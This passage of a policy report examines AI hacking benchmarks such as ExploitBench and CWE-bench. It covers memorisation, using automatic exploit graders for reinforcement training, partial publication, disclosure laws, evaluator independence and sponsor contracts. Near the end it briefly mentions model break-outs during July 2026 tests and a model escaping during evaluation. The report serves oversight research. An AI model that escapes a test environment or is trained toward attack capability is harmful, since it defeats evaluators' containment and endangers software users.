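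Lee and Brumley had the same problem, since people had published write-ups of the V8 flaws. Their instructions begin "You have NO prior knowledge of any vulnerability" and tell the model to ignore anything it thinks it remembers, but instructions can't make a model forget. Their grader also rearranges the memory layout between rounds, which is better protection. They saw models recalling general techniques, as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

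Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has published complete solutions to many of the ExploitGym tasks, so there is less for a model to memorise. However, the missing solutions also leave it unclear which tasks are possible.

### Training on the test

An automatic grader can be used to train a model as well as to score a finished one. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An exploit benchmark with an automatic grader supplies both the tasks and the scores, so anyone who has it and a model they can modify can try to train that model to attack software.

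Lee and Brumley note that developers increasingly use benchmarks for training, and they consider their fixed grading programs an advantage for that. If an AI judge accepts an exploit one time and rejects it the next, the model learns partly from noise. Lee and Brumley also advise against training with the coaching messages on, because the model would learn to rely on them.

ExploitBench's partial credit would probably help a training process even more. GPT-5.5 never reached the top tier in the main test, so a pass-or-fail grader would have left training with no successes to reinforce. ExploitBench also gives credit for earlier steps, such as triggering the flaw, and training can build on each of them.

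The feature that lets ExploitBench precisely measure progress towards an attack therefore also makes it a good way to train a model to carry one out. Lee and Brumley discuss how their benchmark could help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but not the possibility that someone could use it to train a model without safeguards.

A model probably wouldn't learn very much from the 41 flaws alone. A script in the released code matters more, because it prepares a new environment from the identifier of a V8 flaw. Chrome's public issue tracker has plenty of flaws to use. Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate V8 flaws there and kept 185.

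Training would still be expensive. Suppose someone made 1,000 attempts at each of the 41 flaws with GLM-5.1, which cost an average of $6.49 per attempt in the main test:

41 flaws × 1,000 attempts × $6.49 ≈ $266,000

Adjusting the model would add to that cost. The total would be trivial for an AI company and affordable for a government, but it would put off most criminals. Large developers can also build their own training tasks, so a public benchmark probably helps smaller groups most, including university laboratories and companies that make open-weight models. Criminals could also use an open-weight model trained on the benchmark.

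The same concern is more obvious with SCONE-bench. It scores models by how much money they steal, so training on it would reward a model for stealing more.

Biology benchmarks have had less of this problem. Training a model on 279 fixed questions would mostly teach it the answers to them, and no program can grade whether somebody has grown a virus in a laboratory. That may change, because SecureBio has begun to build agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question.

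Keeping tasks private limits training on them to whoever has the tasks. If a sponsor alone held ExploitGym's tasks and graders, it could train its models on them, as OpenAI could with FrontierMath. That training would also give the sponsor a better hacking model to sell to security teams.

The public may be safer if a company with good security and safety filters holds attack tasks than if they are posted online. How much safer depends on where the flaws in those tasks came from. An attacker can collect old flaws from the same databases that Wang and colleagues used, so withholding tasks based on them mostly protects the sponsor's advantage. A leak of unpublished flaws or new exploits, however, could give attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

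### Publishing part of a benchmark

*CWE-bench*, the benchmark of security repairs, has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones. Its builders at the company Collinear AI released the environments, graders and reference repairs for the public tasks, along with all 4,400 attempts at them by 11 AI agents. Collinear will run an agent on the private tasks on request. The table gives some of the success rates.

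| Model | 100 public tasks | 150 withheld tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 52.0% | 44.2% | +7.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.8% | 63.2% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 67.0% | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.8% | 64.5% | −0.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 47.8% | −6.3 |

Collinear published these results along with the tasks, so the models had presumably not trained on any of them. The gaps must then come from luck and from differences between the two groups of tasks. For example, Collinear made public 16 of the 28 tasks on cryptography and secrets, but only 4 of the 25 on checking input. A later model that trained on the public tasks could gain several points without its gap looking unusual.

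Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the withheld ones.

Testing on the withheld tasks is fairly cheap. At an average of $1.85 per attempt, running Claude Opus 5.5 four times on all 150 tasks would cost about $1,110. The main drawback of withholding tasks is that everyone has to trust Collinear's graders for 60% of the benchmark and depend on its willingness to run a test. The public tasks at least let a sceptic judge the quality of its work.

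Collinear also reduced the danger of publication by inserting invented flaws into real open-source programs. An exploit for an invented flaw works only on the benchmark's copy, so a leak would compromise the test without endangering people who use the real program. This idea seems underrated, but an invented flaw may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one, and risk assessors need to know how models perform against software that people use.

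Repair tasks also raise dual-use concerns. An agent in CWE-bench has to find the flaw without a hint, which is also an attacker's first step, and Collinear wrote exploits to check the repairs. But training on the tasks would also teach a model to fix what it finds, so the case for publishing them is stronger than for tasks that reward only the attack.

Another approach is to publish everything and keep adding newer tasks. SCONE-bench's update did this with the 12 thefts from 2026, and the supply is unlikely to run out because criminals keep robbing smart contracts. But the scores are unstable, because one contract holding a lot of money can change the ranking when there are only 12. Results from different years also aren't comparable, since the tasks have changed.

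Builders can also give the tasks only to people they have checked. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) provides the code for VirBench, a test of how well AI agents retrieve virus data, but not the full dataset, because models might memorise the answers. Interested researchers can write to ask for access. The US National Institutes of Health paid for part of the work, so companies protecting a product aren't the only ones that restrict access this way.

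Handling requests by email is reasonable when the worst outcome is a spoiled test. Before sharing working exploits, a builder would have to check who the applicants are and how well they protect their computers. Small academic teams rarely have the staff to do this, while AI companies already run trusted access programmes. Those companies could therefore easily end up deciding who may see the tasks meant to test their own models.

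## What rules and contract terms limit a sponsor's control?

A developer's contract is usually the main limit on its control over a benchmark it pays for. A few new laws require large AI developers to publish safety information, but none requires them to tell the public who paid for a test. Conferences and professional evaluators have their own rules about money, but a developer can mostly avoid these by publishing elsewhere or hiring someone else.

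### State laws in the United States

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not address who funded a test, wrote its tasks or ran the models.

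A summary can be very short. If the PicShrink benchmark were part of such an assessment, the developer could probably comply by reporting that its model scored 40% and that a university team had helped, without mentioning that it had paid for the team's computing.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap for hacking tests. It covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a criminal gang directed itself, using exploits written by a model, would seem to fall outside the definition. Developers will probably report exploit scores anyway, since the same skill matters whether or not a human directs the attack, but a company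 could argue that the definition lets it leave them out.

The duty covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own published safety framework. OpenAI never tied EVMbench scores to a safeguard, so those scores might not qualify. Letting outsiders evaluate an unreleased model also doesn't count as deploying it, so Anthropic could let Lee and Brumley test Claude Mythos Preview without that alone requiring it to publish a report. A large developer must send the state a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, every three months by default, but the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

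Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are better for readers than the terms of METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, where the testers couldn't independently disclose what the company had cut.

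California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could violate this ban by putting a low hacking score in its risk report while advertising a much higher one, but choosing the less alarming of two reasonable scoring rules probably wouldn't violate it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same rules on results, outside evaluators and redactions. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. New York also requires developers to tell the state who owns them, and a privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This could reveal that an investor who helped fund a benchmark also owned part of a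 company whose models were tested on it, though the Act doesn't clearly require officials to publish the list.

A more useful provision lets New York's new AI office consider further publication requirements. The office could perhaps use it to make developers name the funders of the tests they cite, without waiting for another law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

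Neither state requires a developer to pay anyone to check its summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without outside verification, California might enforce its law only in fairly flagrant cases.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act copies most of California's rules and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

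The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It clearly bars a testing company from owning shares in the developer, but a court would have to decide whether it also bars a company that earns most of its income from the developer.

The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, and the Act doesn't require it to rerun benchmarks. But it can see the unredacted documents, and the rules it checks include the ban on misleading statements. If a developer tested its model in five configurations and reported only the weakest, the auditor could find the other four and object. This would be slow, because the developer can forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes.

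The only limit at the federal level is a pledge that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed at a meeting with President Trump in September 2026. Among other things, they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and negotiate from a weak position.

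### The European code

The European Union's rules apply more directly to the tests themselves. Developers can use the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's page on the code. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

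A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. For hacking and other serious risks, the report must include all the relevant test results, the tasks, the scoring method and at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each test. If the samples are transcripts, officials could check them for cheating or grading errors. Five samples would cover only about 4% of Mythos Preview's 123 main runs on ExploitBench, but the AI Office can ask for more.

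The company must also describe the access and "other resources" it gave to outside evaluators. This requirement is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring disclosure of funding, and it should cover at least some in-kind support, such as computing. But only the AI Office gets the description. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company may remove commercially sensitive information from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. It can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

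| | Test results | Outside testers | Who funded a test | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Public summary | Public statement of how far they were involved | Nothing | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with reasons |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Unredacted documents go to the auditor | Not the audit's subject | Conflicts of interest of the audit staff only | The same, from the published audit report |
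| EU code | Full results to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Their reports, or a reason for having none | Resources given to testers, to the AI Office only | Commercial secrets and details of safeguards, from the public version |

Companies that sign the code also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the new model is no riskier than one already assessed. They may go ahead without outside evaluators if they search early and find nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 business days is enough, so a company that set demanding conditions might find nobody. It would have to justify this to the AI Office.

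An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions freely. ExploitGym's team would presumably not count as independent of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because employees of all three were among the authors. Irregular is a harder case because it has several customers, and the code doesn't set a share of revenue above which an evaluator becomes dependent. The AI Office has held a workshop on the question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

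Independent evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety blocks. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. Developers also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. That promise would have protected the FrontierMath problems that Epoch typed into the ChatGPT website, if the code had covered that test. It may be hard to apply to hacking tests, though, because the break-outs of July 2026 gave developers good reason to insist on watching such tests.

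Under the code, a developer includes outside evaluators' reports in its submission only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. This protects evaluators from having a developer release their work without consent, but it doesn't give them a right to publish or release them from a contract that forbids publication.

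### Conferences and evaluators' standards

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required authors since 2020 to disclose who funded their work and any competing financial interests. The rule covers only papers the conference accepts, so it didn't apply to the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper, which Epoch posted online itself without disclosing OpenAI's funding. It also doesn't cover company announcements or system cards, where most people first see a hacking score. The usual NeurIPS template hides the funding statement during review to keep authors anonymous, so reviewers may judge a scoring rule without knowing who paid for the benchmark.

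Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. In September 2026 it then published an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and be open about the terms on which they work. It also calls for AI companies not to own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.

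These conditions are stricter than any the laws impose. The rule on other business might exclude Epoch, which OpenAI has paid both to build a benchmark and to audit it. But the letter concerns evaluators inside companies, and nobody has to follow it when commissioning a benchmark.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that the standard is lenient about family and friends, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's satirical example, Andy founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor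 owns them but doesn't expressly stop the competitor from controlling them.

The Forum could close some of these gaps with a few lines requiring evaluators to report job offers and banning control by competitors. A complete ban on past ties, however, would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because they have worked for the companies that make them. Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator. No standard that binds only evaluators could fix this, since the developer decides who gets access.

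### Disclosure from the start

Contracts can cover what the laws leave out. The simplest term would require the sponsor's name to be public from the first day and the benchmark's builder to tell contributors before they begin work. This addresses the failure at FrontierMath, where mathematicians wrote problems without knowing that OpenAI would own them. Epoch has since adopted the practice. For a hacking benchmark, the disclosure should list credits and staff time as well as cash, and state who ran each model. Such a disclosure would have revealed the disagreement between Anthropic's and the researchers' accounts of ExploitBench before publication.

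Canada's AI safety institute also wants evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest, though proportionately, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Sponsors might object that disclosing a commission tells competitors which skills they are working on, but that justifies only keeping the details private for a while, not withholding the sponsor's name. Researchers worry more that readers will dismiss good work because a company paid for it. Some will, and the medical evidence suggests that this isn't entirely unfair. Disclosure didn't remove the bias in drug trials, but it let Lundh and colleagues measure it.

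### A right to publish, with a deadline for review

The builder should be free to publish the scores, and the sponsor should have a limited time to ask for the removal of dangerous details. Suppose the builder of the PicShrink benchmark finishes a report on 1 March. The contract might work like this:

- By 15 March, the sponsor lists any passages that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.
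- On 31 March, the builder publishes the scores and the method, whether or not the sponsor has replied, and marks anything it has removed.
- By 30 May, which is 90 days after the report, the builder publishes the withheld exploits, or earlier if PicShrink's maintainers have released a fix.

A sponsor with no deadline to respond doesn't need a veto, because it can delay its answer until a newer model makes the score irrelevant, which might take three months in this field.

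Epoch kept its right to publish scores in both the FrontierMath contract and its work for xAI. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Neither arrangement seems to have stopped the companies from paying or cooperating. Some maintainers never respond, as the SCONE-bench researchers found, so the builder should be able to withhold an exploit beyond the 90-day limit, but the sponsor should not be able to do so alone.

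Developers can reasonably object to publishing scores for unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), speaking for the companies, calls outside assessments valuable "in appropriate contexts" and stresses that they must be secure. The contract could delay publication of such a model's score until release, as long as the benchmark's builder could warn a government in the meantime. It would also need to set a final date after which the builder could publish anyway, in case the developer never released the model but kept using it internally.

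### Equal access for rival models

FrontierMath's owner could practise on questions its competitors had not seen. A contract can prevent this by giving every developer the same practice material, or none, and by requiring the builder to test all models with the same limits and comparable harnesses.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that developers hand their private tests to outside organisations, which would keep the tasks private and run them on many companies' models. Epoch sells any company access to the verifiers for its newest mathematics benchmark, and Collinear will run an agent on its private tasks on request.

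A sponsor who gets no advantage has less reason to pay, and some would leave. But OpenAI bought access to Epoch's verifiers even though its competitors could buy it too. A developer also gains benefits that don't depend on exclusive access, such as a credible score and early warning about its own model.

The builder of a hacking benchmark can't sell its grader as freely as Epoch sells verifiers. The builder could still run every company's model itself, because a company needs only the score. However, the tasks would pass through the developers' servers.

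### Answers held by a neutral party

If a sponsor doesn't hold the answers, it can't train on them or use them to choose between experimental models. Epoch withholds the answers from sponsors for part of FrontierMath, and Collinear does so for most of its repair tasks. For exploit tasks, a neutral party should hold the whole task, not just the answer.

Developers can find real grading mistakes, as an Anthropic researcher did in CORE-Bench. Those mistakes might have lasted much longer if Anthropic had seen only Claude's final score. A compromise would let each developer read its own model's transcripts on a sample of tasks and dispute the grading. A neutral party would decide each dispute, apply any correction to every model, and replace the tasks shown to the developer.

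It is also hard to find a neutral party that can keep attack tools safe. A university laboratory may be neutral but have weak security, while a security company may have strong security but sell services to the developers. Governments might be the best choice for the most dangerous material, although the router fault in the UK institute's Zero Energy test shows that they make mistakes too.

### Payment that doesn't depend on the result

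A bonus for a flattering score would be a crude form of corruption, and there is no public evidence that any developer has offered one. Illinois will ban such bonuses for auditors, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks for the same ban for embedded evaluators. Sponsors have little reason to object to a ban, partly because they give up little by accepting it.

The larger danger is that an evaluator fears losing the next contract. An unwelcome report could close an evaluator that gets $3 million of its $4 million annual income from one developer, but would lose it only a tenth of that income if ten customers paid $400,000 each. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* therefore proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should have no seats on its board. Multi-year contracts paid in advance can also help. Similarly, developers should give academics all their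 model credits before the first result, not in instalments.

A pooled fund would limit a sponsor's control further, because the evaluator would not know which company's money it was spending. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into one and that the Frontier Model Forum help start it. The plan's weakness is that member companies govern the Forum, which already runs the AI Safety Fund. The companies could instead pay their shares to a body on which they have no votes, but they would have to agree to give up control over how it spent their money.

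Even then, the fund could pay only for access that developers were willing to give. A contract could guarantee an evaluator access to a developer's next two models, whatever it finds in the first. This would answer much of Bak-Coleman's objection about future access, but none of the published agreements includes such a guarantee. Developers would probably refuse to commit so far ahead, because an evaluator might be careless or let a model escape. A contract could let them end access after a security failure, provided that someone other than the developer decided whether one had occurred.
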